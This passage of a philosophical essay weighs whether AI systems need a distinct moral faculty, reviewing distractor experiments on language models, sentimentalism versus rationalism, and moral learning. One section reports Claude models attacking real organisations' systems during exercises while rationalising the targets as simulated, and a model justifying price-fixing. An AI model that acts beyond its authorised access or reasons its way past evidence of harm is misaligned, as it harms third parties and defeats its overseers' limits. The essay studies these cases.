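| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 0.18 | None |
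| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 0.20 | None |
| Recognising missing information | DeepSeek V3 0.22, Llama 3.3 0.20, GPT-4o 0.17, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.16 | Gemini 1.5 Flash ahead of the public |

The philosophers did not differ significantly from the public on any ability. In their July 2026 revision, Kilov and colleagues conclude that current tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because the tests don't require models to find what matters for themselves.

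On the new stories, the models fell behind only in identifying and weighting features. They gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did, which is roughly the pattern a defender of the framing form would expect. But three of the six models identified features as well as the public. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the drop. The published scenarios may have been in the training data, which would have inflated the models' first scores. Each experiment also compared the models with a different group of people, so a model's score could fall because the human answers were better.

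A more important limitation concerns the framing form. The instructions told every model that the questions would be about moral aspects of a story, then asked what the character should consider, so the prompt had already signalled that moral features were relevant. Kilov and colleagues did not test whether a model asked only to assess a home for a cat would mention the children.

### Irrelevant feelings

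Noticing what matters morally also involves ignoring irrelevant details. Some psychologists report that people are more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics question the experiments. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in AI in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). They collected 60 "moral distractors", half short texts and half images, split equally between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. An unpleasant text might describe a foul smell. They excluded extreme events, such as a death in the family, that could reasonably excuse someone from a duty. They then placed the distractors before moral questions and measured how the probability of each answer changed in three small models and the larger GPT-4.1.

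In dilemmas with no clearly right answer, the texts shifted the probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Where one option was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made a small Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose it. Most of that drop probably came from adding an unrelated passage, whatever its emotional tone, because the gap between unpleasant and neutral texts was at most 9 points for any model.

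Emotion had a clearer effect when the models judged other people's conduct. Unpleasant distractor texts made a small Gemma model 48 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong than no distractor did, and 53 points more likely than neutral ones did. When the models judged longer accounts of real disputes from Reddit, their answers still shifted, but in no consistent direction across models.

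Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them. Letting a small Qwen model reason before answering did not help much either. In its written reasoning, it treated a description of an untidy roommate as a clue to the mood of the person in the scenario, and used that to predict what the person would probably do. It should have been judging the behaviour, and reasoning for longer about the wrong question would not correct that mistake.

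*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships usually made models 5 to 15 points more likely to choose an action that broke a rule. Such a change isn't always a mistake, because consequences and relationships can be good reasons to break a rule. A model that never changed its answer might overlook those reasons.

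### Overlooking the evidence during a task

Much more capable models have also misread their situation. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Because of that connection, what would have been a harmless exercise was an attack on real organisations.

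Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic gave separate copies of the model individual pieces of that evidence without the preceding events, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence, but did not use that ability well in the middle of the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. In another of its examples, Claude Fable 5 found a justification for price-fixing in a business exercise after earlier calling it unethical, which is close to ethical fading in people.

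Anthropic's reruns help distinguish failing to notice a moral question from lacking the motive to act on it. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its conduct hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that noticing was not its main problem. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack. When the researchers added clues that it lacked permission, it went ahead much less often, as one would expect if it had failed to consider permission before.

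A third, unreleased model ran many checks and wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. All these interpretations are uncertain because a model's written reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack because they believed the targets were simulated, but it later decided that this explanation relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

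### Is noticing just intelligence?

A defender of the general-reasoning view can accept these failures but deny that they reveal a missing faculty. Recognizing what is relevant is a large part of intelligence, as Müller and Cannon assume in their account of frame widening. On this view, a model that overlooks the thin children is just an immature reasoner, and a better reasoner would notice them.

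People make similar mistakes when what they overlook is not moral. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman describe an exercise in which people choose between four investment funds. Most choose one called Fortitude, which has excellent and steady returns. Even sophisticated investors tend to overlook the statistical fact that nobody can beat the market by so much for so long without volatility. Fortitude's figures came from a fund that had invested with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, so the investors who chose it endorsed a fraud. Shaw and colleagues likewise leave open whether their distractors affect moral judgment in particular or whether the effect is one case of a general tendency for a prompt's mood to affect a model's answers.

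There is also some evidence that the problem shrinks as models improve. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotional cues reversed up to 20 percent of verdicts across seven models, and that more capable models were less susceptible. Shaw and colleagues also found smaller effects in GPT-4.1 than in the small models. However, the effects were only weakly related to size overall, and some larger models were more easily distracted than smaller ones.

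Immature reasoning is a poor explanation when the agent clearly has the ability it fails to use. Watching an advertisement about children did not make people more intelligent, and the copies of Mythos 5 that read the evidence better were the same model as the others. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models may have done better because they are more intelligent, but Anthropic also found that more training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning, and thinks this may explain part of the improvement.

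Being able to notice something is different from being disposed to look for it. No agent can check every decision for everything that might matter. An accountant searching the logistics company's records for tax errors might never think about the length of drivers' shifts, and we would not conclude that the accountant was unintelligent or lacked a moral faculty. Something like a habit, a rule or concern for the drivers has to prompt the check, and general reasoning might then be able to carry it out. If so, the framing form is right that general reasoning can fail to start moral reflection, but general reasoning may need no more than a standing instruction to consider who could be hurt.

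None of these experiments compares how often models notice moral problems with how often they notice other kinds. A fairer test would give models an ordinary scheduling task and hide two problems in the records, such as a pattern of injuries and a pattern of errors in the fuel invoices. The two would be equally hard to spot, and neither would affect deliveries. If more capable models reported both at similar rates, that would support the view that noticing moral problems is part of general intelligence. If they reported the invoice errors but still missed the injuries, their difficulty would be with moral questions in particular.

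## Whether moral judgment rests on feeling or on reason

Even if the logistics system detects that its night shifts injure drivers, it still needs the premise that injuries are bad. Philosophers have argued for about three hundred years over where people get such premises. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgment rests on feeling, while rationalists hold that it rests on reason. The dispute bears on the inputs form of the separate-faculty view because feeling is the obvious candidate for an unusual source of moral inputs.

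### What each side thinks feeling contributes

In the 1720s Francis Hutcheson argued that people have a moral sense, which makes us feel approval when we see kindness and dislike when we see cruelty, before we have worked out whether either does us any good. We admire generous people in ancient history, though they can do nothing for us. Hutcheson thought that feeling works like perception, and that reason only helps us find ways to bring about what we already approve of.

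David Hume wrote that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that your nature makes you feel blame when you contemplate it. Two recent philosophers have defended similar views with evidence from psychology. Jesse Prinz holds that to judge something wrong is to have a sentiment against it, which is a disposition to feel emotions such as anger or guilt. Shaun Nichols gives feeling a smaller role. On his account, people learn a body of rules, and strong feelings about what some of the rules forbid lead them to treat those rules as moral rather than as etiquette.

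Immanuel Kant thought reason alone determines what is right. He thought an agent should test the principle behind an action by considering whether it could will everyone to act on it. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe such promises. Kant recognised a moral feeling, respect for the moral law, but he thought it resulted from understanding the law. If he was right, a reasoner with no other feelings could work out its duties.

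*Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (May, 2019) summarises a book in which the philosopher Joshua May defends a more modest rationalism, one that does not try to derive morality from pure reason. He argues that people reach moral judgments by inference, much of it unconscious, and that feelings help only as they help with any other kind of thinking, for instance by drawing attention to something.

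### Judging without reasons

Around 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 31 students about several odd stories. In the best known, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20 percent of the students said this was OK. The interviewer then argued with the others, reminding them that the story ruled out the harms they mentioned, but by the end the share who thought it was OK had risen only to 32 percent. Many people who hear the story eventually say they can't explain why it is wrong, but they just know it is. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

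It became a main support for his social intuitionist model. In this model, a quick intuition, such as a flash of revulsion, causes the judgment, and people usually reason afterwards to justify it. The model is "social" because people's arguments mostly affect others, by prompting new intuitions in them.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students probably had reasons all along. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

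The researchers then repeated Haidt's interview with 28 students. Twenty-one disapproved, and 15 of them chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 believed the siblings' actions would have bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of those they asked said they had felt pressed to drop the point, or had assumed they were meant to answer as if no harm could result.

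In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. To qualify, a student had to believe both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Fourteen qualified, and four of them had said that the act was not OK. In interviews, one changed her verdict, one changed her principle and one explained that he had only been describing what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

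Royzman's rule may be too strict, because people often accept a reason that played no part in their decision. Someone who can't be bothered to go swimming, for example, might agree that the beach would be crowded anyway. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues gave the story to 110 people and found that 12 of the 22 who saw nothing wrong with the act had still endorsed one of the principles that supposedly explained why others condemned it. When they applied Royzman's rule, 14 people qualified and none was dumbfounded. When they excluded only people who had both endorsed a principle and stated it in their own words, 52 qualified, and eight of those admitted to having no reason.

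So dumbfounding probably happens, but only to a minority, since most people in McHugh and colleagues' study could give a reason. It also gives sentimentalism only limited support, because a person who can't explain a moral verdict may have reached it through either a feeling or an inference they were not aware of. Native speakers of English can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and this doesn't show that grammar rests on emotion.

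### Disgust and harsher verdicts

Psychologists can test more directly whether feeling causes moral verdicts by changing the feeling and keeping the facts the same. They have mostly used disgust for this, because people can feel it without thinking that anyone has done wrong. In the earliest published experiment, researchers hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, which was "take" for some and "often" for others. The participants then judged behaviour more harshly when its description contained their word. In another experiment, people judged various misdeeds more harshly after researchers released a foul-smelling spray in the room.

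Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They measured the effect as

*d* = (average harshness with disgust − average harshness without) / standard deviation.

Across all the experiments, *d* was 0.11. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted person would be harsher than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that positive results were easier to publish. After a statistical correction for missing studies, the estimate was −0.01.

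Even the estimate of 0.11 may be too high. In one experiment, people sat at a filthy desk and may have been annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. If so, they already disapproved of somebody before they read the first story. Landy and Goodwin think this problem affects most of the experiments in some form, since it is a little rude to expose volunteers to something revolting without warning.

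The effect did seem larger when the disgust came through taste or smell. In a 2011 experiment with 57 people, those who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged six stories much more harshly than those who drank water (*d* = 1.09). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people, reported in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. The stories included a man who eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes. On a scale of wrongness from 0 to 100, the average rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. One analysis did find a reliable difference between the bitter drink and water, but disgust is a poor explanation for it, since ratings after the fruit punch were at least as harsh. The tonic did disgust people, with an average disgust rating of 5.8 out of 7. *The Effects of Disgust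 on Moral Judgments*, which tested 1,412 people, also found no direct effect, even among people who are especially sensitive to their bodily states.

These results count against the claim that any passing feeling can drive a moral judgment. They are much weaker evidence about feelings that respond to the act itself. People may be good at setting aside a bad smell because it has nothing to do with bribery, but their anger at the politician may still shape what they think of him. Landy and Goodwin accept that anger or some other unmeasured feeling could be the main influence on moral judgment.

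### Trolleys in the brain scanner

Joshua Greene, then a philosophy graduate student at Princeton, studied feelings of that kind using a well-known pair of cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say they would flip a switch to send it towards one person instead, but would not push somebody in front of it to stop it, although one person dies and five live either way. In Greene and colleagues' *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), two groups of nine people judged 60 dilemmas while a scanner recorded their brain activity, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2001). Scientific American's *Brain Imaging Hints at Emotion's Role in Moral Judgments* reports that areas associated with emotion were much more active for cases like pushing than for cases like the switch.

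The researchers called the pushing cases "personal". According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers, they defined a case as personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from merely diverting an existing threat. In a second study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene and colleagues looked at hard personal dilemmas in which producing the best overall result requires a personal violation. In these cases they also found activity in areas associated with abstract reasoning and self-control.

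In the dual-process model of moral judgment, a fast emotional response makes people reluctant to push one person to their death to save five, while a slower process of reasoning favours saving the greater number. In hard cases the two compete. The model partly supports both sides, because feeling would explain one kind of moral verdict and reasoning another. If the model is right, a reasoner without feeling could still make moral judgments, but would be too ready to sacrifice one person for five.

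The scans support the model less firmly than they first seem to. Activity in an "emotion area" may not indicate emotion, since, as May points out, the same brain networks also take part in learning and unconscious inference. Even if the activity was emotional, the scans don't show whether people refused to push because they were upset or were upset because they thought pushing would be wrong. The two kinds of case also differ in that the person on the footbridge dies as a means of stopping the trolley, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect of diverting it. An analysis of more than 100 studies, with over 24,000 participants, found that people judge harm as a means to be somewhat worse than harm as a side effect. They could be applying that distinction in both cases, with or without a surge of emotion.

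Some evidence also counts against linking reasoning with choosing the greater good. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Those told to think about reasons became more sensitive to moral norms than those told to rely on intuition, and were more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and support actions that prevented it. If the norm against harming people rested on emotion alone, thinking about reasons should not have strengthened it.

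### The case for ordinary inference

May thinks these experiments fit a simpler picture, in which people make moral judgments much as they make any others. When a film opens on two people in separate rooms of a house, both looking sad and angry, viewers may infer that they are a couple who have just had a fight, without consciously going through the steps. Moral judgments similarly depend on what people infer about how much harm an act did, whether the agent meant it, and whether the agent did the harm or only let it happen.

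Feelings affect this process, and May gives the example of someone who comes to believe that their country should take in Syrian refugees only after watching a video about them. The video arouses compassion, which makes the viewer attend to suffering they had not fully taken in. But surprise at an unexpected mathematical claim can also direct a person's attention and change what they infer, so in May's view emotion has no special role in moral judgment.

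Many moral emotions also seem to come after the judgment. People feel sorry for a student who missed classes because of a car accident, but not for one who went out of town with friends. People who become vegetarians for moral reasons are more likely to start finding meat disgusting. May also doubts Nichols's evidence. People may treat a norm as slightly more like a convention when they have no strong feelings about it, but this doesn't establish that a norm must evoke strong feelings to be moral. Sentimentalists often cite psychopaths, who feel little guilt or compassion, but psychopaths also have problems with attention and learning that could explain any trouble they have with moral judgment.

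### From facts to verdicts

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen agrees with much of this in *What Is Sentimentalism?* but argues that it doesn't refute sentimentalism. Sentimentalists never denied that moral judgment involves a lot of inference. Hume wrote that "much reasoning should precede" the sentiment that settles the matter. The research on harm and intention shows how people work out what happened and who was responsible. A sentimentalist can accept all of it and still hold that it takes a feeling to get from "he meant to hurt her" to "he did wrong".

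Kauppinen illustrates the gap with a short argument: Clinton lied, lying is wrong, so Clinton did something wrong. Anyone can draw that conclusion, but the reasoner also needs a source for the premise that lying is wrong. If they inferred it, that inference needed a moral premise too, and so on. The chain has to start with something that nobody inferred. One traditional answer is that some moral truths are self-evident to anyone who understands them. Many sentimentalists answer that we resent particular lies and generalise from those cases. May describes how people reason from moral principles, but Kauppinen could find no account in the book of how they reach those principles by reasoning.

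The regress argument is a good reply to May, but it doesn't establish that the starting points of moral reasoning are feelings. Scientists also start from an assumption, that the future will resemble the past, which they can't prove without relying on it.

Kauppinen argues for feeling by pointing to a parallel between emotions and widely shared moral principles. Social animals evolved to dislike cheats, those who fail to return favours and those who grab more than their share. Other primates react in similar ways, so the reactions probably don't depend on moral beliefs. People almost everywhere also think such behaviour is wrong. Kauppinen argues that this match is easy to explain if morality grew out of the emotions, but is a coincidence if people discovered morality by reason.

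A rationalist could reply that cheating does real damage to groups, and that both evolution and careful thought would respond to that damage. But a thinker would already have to care about the damage or have some other reason to count it as bad. The parallel is fairly good evidence that feeling had a part in how human morality began, but it does not settle whether every moral reasoner needs feeling.

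### Could a reasoner without feeling manage?

The answer depends on whether feeling is supposed to cause moral judgments, provide our evidence for them, or be part of what it is to make one. Kauppinen distinguishes these claims and notes that a sentimentalist can accept one and reject the others. The experiments on moral dumbfounding, disgust and trolley problems are almost entirely about whether feeling causes moral judgments.

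If feeling is only a cause, a reasoner without it could still make moral judgments if something else could cause them. Adam Smith, a sentimentalist, thought that most of our moral judgments follow general rules that reason has drawn from experience, and that only our first perceptions of right and wrong must come from feeling. Later thinkers can adopt the rules without having the original feelings. Kauppinen similarly argues that if people who never respond emotionally learned their moral views from people who do, emotion still explains those views indirectly.

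The same applies to language models. They can produce the verdict that it is wrong to exhaust drivers, but even if they feel nothing, this would support rationalism only if they could reach such verdicts without any human reactions to learn from. Models trained on ordinary human writing have learned from many people who were angry, ashamed or sorry about things. Sentimentalists would expect a good learner to pick up the pattern, and rationalists would expect the same verdicts because that writing also contains people's reasons. For the logistics system, though, the origin of the premise may not matter, since it can reason from the premise that injuries are bad if it can learn this from people.

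If feelings are evidence for moral judgments, a system without them would be more seriously limited. Suppose we find out that lying is wrong by resenting particular lies. A system that could not resent anything could still reflect on morality, but it would have to rely on other people's reports of their feelings, much as a blind person relies on others to know that ripe tomatoes are red. It could learn a great deal this way, and it could notice when people were inconsistent, for example if they were outraged by injuries to drivers but indifferent to the same injuries among warehouse staff. It would have more trouble with a new kind of case, to which nobody had yet reacted, or if almost everybody's reactions were wrong. In a slave-owning society, it might find few reports of outrage at slavery and would have to work out that slavery was wrong from people's reactions to cruelty and theft.

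Moral reflection would be out of reach for a system without feelings only if feeling is part of moral judgment itself. If Prinz is right that it is, a system that can't feel anger or guilt can't judge that anything is wrong. It could report that people would condemn the night shifts and reason faultlessly about their view, as an anthropologist might with a taboo she doesn't share. But it would never reach a moral conclusion of its own about the delivery target.

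Even this depends on what "feeling" means. Kauppinen describes sentimentalism as a family of views about emotions "or more broadly pro- and con-attitudes". Such an attitude may need no inner experience. The logistics system already has something like a con-attitude to late parcels, since it works to prevent them. If a similar attitude to injuries is enough for moral judgment, the system doesn't need a capacity for emotion, and engineers might be able to train the attitude into it. A sentimentalist who thinks moral judgment requires real guilt or anger would not accept this attitude as enough.

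No experiment described here tests whether feeling is part of moral judgment itself. Philosophers who think it is argue mainly from the way moral judgments guide action. Someone who judges an act wrong normally has some inclination to avoid it, whereas a belief that it is raining does not by itself make anyone want to do anything. This difference would be easy to understand if moral judgments were partly feelings. The argument depends on the claim that moral judgments motivate people by themselves.

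## Whether moral sensitivity is learned by general means

Young children come to see that tripping someone on purpose is worse than tripping them by accident. If they learn this the way they learn how objects fall and what words mean, moral sensitivity may not need a special source, which would support the general-reasoning view. If children instead have inborn moral rules, those rules would be a good candidate for a separate faculty.

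### Railton's proposal

Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that children learn moral sensitivity by general means. He defines moral sensitivity roughly as a reliable capacity to detect morally relevant features and respond to them appropriately.

His account begins with prediction. Babies form expectations about what will happen next and adjust them when they are wrong. Much of what matters to a baby depends on other people, and understanding what people want and believe makes them easier to predict. By nine months, babies can work out people's goals from their behaviour.

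Predictions improve further when a child represents how things are for other people as well as for herself. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, compares this with a foraging animal's mental map, which shows the layout of a place from no particular position. In his example, a child whom an adult happens to favour still needs to know that the adult plays favourites, because favourites change.

The models that animals and children build of the world also include evaluations. An animal's map is useful because it shows where the food and the danger are, and a child's model of people includes who is reliable and who is likely to hurt someone. The same information often serves several purposes. Knowing whether an adult did something by accident helps a child predict what the adult will do next, decide whether to learn from them, and judge whether they meant harm.

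Railton thinks that sensitivity to moral features and sensitivity to evidence grow together. Moral and scientific thinking both aim to be impartial, general, consistent and independent of authority, and both are meant to guide what people think and do. He notes that three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is unduly harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason.

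Railton conjectures that if the two kinds of sensitivity have a common root, moral sensitivity in a highly intelligent AI system might not be "easily removed" without serious damage to its other abilities. His main reason is that human intelligence depends heavily on cooperation. A shared language, for example, survives only because enough speakers use it sincerely. He accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but argues that the ability to exploit a community's trust is different from the ability to build a community that is good at gaining knowledge.

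The proposal is weakest in the step from knowing what hurts people to treating it as a reason not to hurt them, which Müller and Cannon's argument also needs. Railton says that morality has a concern with harm and benefit that science lacks. He argues that a good model of people must represent harms as they experience them, but a con artist needs such a model too. He says an artificial system could manage without feelings if it modelled other people well and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals. Learning to predict people would give the system such a model, but it is less clear that it would make the system give their goals intrinsic weight.

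Railton cites experiments in which babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. But Heyes (2019) reports in *Is Morality a Gadget?* that other researchers found this preference in only 37 percent of their experiments. In the original version, the climber also bounced at the top of the hill, and babies may simply have liked the bouncing. Better evidence comes from toddlers, who will try to help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward. Toddlers seem to give weight to other people's goals, but this doesn't show that they learned to do so by predicting people.

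### An inborn moral grammar

John Mikhail and Marc Hauser have defended the main rival account, the moral grammar hypothesis. It builds on the linguist Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which holds that some knowledge of language must be inborn because children know far more than they hear or are taught. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) apply this argument to morality. Mikhail's example is the principle of double effect, under which causing harm as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. To judge by this principle, a child has to divide an action into ends, means and side effects, and few parents explain how to do that.

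The main evidence comes from trolley problems. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues collected answers from about 5,000 website visitors. Two of their cases were close to the familiar switch and footbridge problems, which differ in several ways. In another two, someone can throw a switch to send a train onto a loop of track that leads back to the five people. These two cases differed only in whether the death was a means of saving the five or a side effect.

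| Character | What happens to the one person | Share who found the act permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Denise | Dies as a side effect when she turns the train onto a side track | 89% |
| Frank | Dies when Frank shoves him in front of the train to stop it | 11% |
| Ned | Stands on the loop, where his body stops the train | 56% |
| Oscar | Stands on the loop in front of a heavy object that stops the train | 72% |

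People judged Denise's act more permissible than Frank's in every group large enough to test, whatever their age, religion or education. But of the 330 people whose explanations the researchers scored, 70 percent failed to identify any factual difference between the two cases. Only 3 of 23 identified one between Ned's case and Oscar's. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, similarly found that people often mentioned physical contact, or the difference between acting and failing to act, but generally not the difference between means and side effects.

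These results suggest that people use a principle they can't state, but not that the principle is inborn, since people can also learn things they can't explain. The agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it looks because most participants came from English-speaking countries and may have had similar upbringings. The principle seems to explain only part of the pattern, since the cases that isolate it, Ned's and Oscar's, differ by 16 percentage points, whereas Denise's and Frank's differ by 78.

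### Learning rules from examples

In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols replies that statistical learning can produce subtle moral rules from ordinary examples. The learner needs to notice what is missing from the examples as well as what is in them.

Suppose a child hears adults condemn five acts, each a case of causing harm. The rules "don't cause harm" and "don't cause harm or let it happen" would both fit. Suppose also that half of all violations of the wider rule are cases of letting harm happen. If adults were enforcing the wider rule and the child heard about violations at random, the chance that all five would be cases of causing harm is (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 32. Under the narrower rule, it is certain. A child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now think the narrower one 32 times as likely as the wider one, although nobody has told her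 that causing harm differs from allowing it. Nichols and his colleagues found that adults make inferences of this kind when they learn made-up rules.

A defender of moral grammar could answer that the child must already have both rules in mind as possibilities, and that this may be the inborn part. The calculation also starts from acts that adults have condemned, so it explains how a child could work out the scope of a prohibition but not why anyone began to object to harm.

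Railton replies differently to the moral grammar hypothesis. He argues that before a baby could use an inborn rule against intentional harm, she would have to recognise harm and intention in a confusing stream of sights and sounds. If general learning can do that, it may be able to teach her the rule too. He also doubts that babies get too little evidence to learn such rules, since they spend many months watching people.

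Railton's informal polls of his students suggest that people rely on this broad social understanding when they judge trolley problems. In one case, the only way to stop the trolley is to beckon to a man across the track, so that he steps in front of it and dies. Between 60 and 70 percent of students say you should not, although you never touch him. In another, you wave five people off the track, but the same gesture leads a different man onto it. Between 70 and 90 percent say you should wave. The principle of double effect would explain this difference, but not why about 80 percent also approve of using a man's body to stop the trolley on a loop.

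Trust fits all the cases better. Most students would trust a roommate less after learning that the roommate had pushed or beckoned to the man, but not after hearing about the switch, the loop or the wave. Railton suggests that people judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it. But students may instead lose trust in the roommate because they already think the act was wrong.

### Learning from other people

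Heyes treats culture as a third source of moral development, one that the debate over inborn rules versus individual learning can leave out. She defines culture as information that people inherit from others through social interaction. She distinguishes learning *about* people from learning *from* them. A baby learns about people when it learns to recognise faces by looking at them, whether or not those people can recognise faces themselves. A child learning to read aloud is learning from people, because listening to them only helps if they can read.

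People can learn from others what even a clever individual would be unlikely to discover alone. Children in West Africa learn from adults how to grate, wash and boil bitter cassava to remove its cyanide. If they relied on trial and error, they would probably die of poisoning before they found a safe method. Some moral knowledge may be similar, if it took generations to learn which ways of treating people cause trouble.

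Adults can teach moral norms without intending to. If a father is visibly upset when his daughter refuses to share her toys, she can learn from his reaction that she should share. Heyes argues that very simple learning might be enough, since rats and pigeons often continue a behaviour long after the rewards stop, especially if the rewards were irregular. Adults may also pass on more than they realise. In one experiment she describes, parents discussing a picture book with their four-year-olds mentioned fairness more often when explaining why to help members of a child's own group than when explaining why to help outsiders.

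Heyes argues that researchers have too often assumed that early moral behaviour is inborn, and have spent too little time observing what children experience. She does not claim to know how much of morality is cultural.

### Stored values and planning

Even if children learn moral sensitivity by general means, it matters what kind of learning they use. Greene's *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017) draws on a proposal that Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett made independently in 2013. They applied computer scientists' distinction between model-free and model-based learning to morality. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in a given situation, based on how well that action has worked before. A model-based learner stores information about what actions lead to, and calculates the value of each action from that information when it has to choose.

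In one experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They then let it eat until it wants no more and put it back beside the lever. Under some conditions, the rat starts pressing again. It has stored a positive value for pressing, and that value does not change when the rat stops being hungry.

A stored value for pushing someone could persist in the same way. Suppose a learner updates the value after each push by the rule

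new value = old value + 0.5 × (outcome − old value).

Suppose the value a child stores for pushing someone starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each new outcome. She pushes other children three times, and each time the outcome is −10 because the other child cries and she is told off. The stored value falls to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. Years later, she could push a colleague out of the path of a reversing van. The push would cause a bruise, worth −2, but prevent a serious injury, worth +8. A planner adds these to get +6, compares that with 0 for doing nothing, and pushes. A purely model-free learner that did not distinguish this situation from the earlier ones would still have −8.75 stored for pushing, so it would do nothing. If it pushed anyway, the stored value would rise only to about −1.4, and it would take a second rescue to make it positive.

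Most people would save the colleague, because they can plan in addition to relying on stored values. Cushman and Crockett propose that these two kinds of learning underlie the fast and slow processes in the dual-process model of moral judgment. But planning still needs a moral input, which here is the +8 for preventing the injury.

### Greene's objection

Greene once suggested that our horror at pushing someone off a footbridge came from an inborn response specific to personal harm. He now thinks learning plays the dominant role and that any genetic influence probably works through general systems. He also agrees with Railton that moral intuitions can come from sophisticated learning, but objects that such learning can still produce misguided intuitions.

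He argues that good intuitions require good data and a good trainer. The data must resemble the cases in which someone will use the intuition. Learning to fish in the Caribbean, for example, may be poor preparation for ice fishing in Manitoba. Pushing people into danger nearly always ends badly, so it makes sense that we learn to recoil from it. In the footbridge problem, we have to imagine that pushing someone is guaranteed to have the best result, and nothing in our experience has prepared us for that.

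Training produces good moral intuitions only if it rewards the right things. Railton describes a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury, drops her usual detached style and wins by speaking from the heart. Greene imagines an even more perceptive prosecutor who senses the jurors' racial fears and uses them to convict an innocent man. Both lawyers have learned to read people extremely well. Greene thinks our intuitions work fairly well for everyday life within a group but are unreliable in disagreements between groups, because each group rewards its members for sharing its views.

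Railton's beckoning case is a problem for the simplest version of Greene's explanation. Hardly anyone has learned from painful experience not to beckon to people, yet most students object to it in this case. Greene allows that our responses may depend on features researchers haven't identified, and that some intuitions may come from unconscious models. He argues that these intuitions would still be hard to change, just as a new grammatical rule would sound wrong for a while after we learned it.

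Greene's objection weakens the optimistic conclusion that general learning will lead to good values, but it does not support a separate moral faculty. He recognises that more planning would not fully solve the problem. A rat that plans well will still eat tasty food containing a slow poison if nothing in its model connects the food with dying. Greene prefers to judge actions by their consequences, and he accepts that this approach also rests on basic value claims, such as that happiness is good.

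### A general learner with a human childhood

People could learn moral sensitivity through an entirely general mechanism, but from experience that is specific to human childhood. A baby depends on other people for almost everything and has to trust them before she has any evidence that they are trustworthy. They comfort her, punish her and care what becomes of her. This gives her unusually strong reasons to learn what people feel and what they will not tolerate. A system with the same learning mechanism, trained only on delivery records, might become very sensitive to traffic but hardly sensitive to injuries.

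In that case, the general-reasoning view would be right about the mechanism, but greater intelligence would not be enough to produce moral sensitivity. A weaker version of the inputs form of the separate-faculty view would survive, in which the unusual source of moral inputs is a kind of upbringing. Engineers might provide a substitute for that upbringing. Language models have no childhood, but they learn from the writing of people who had one, which in Heyes's terms is largely learning from people.

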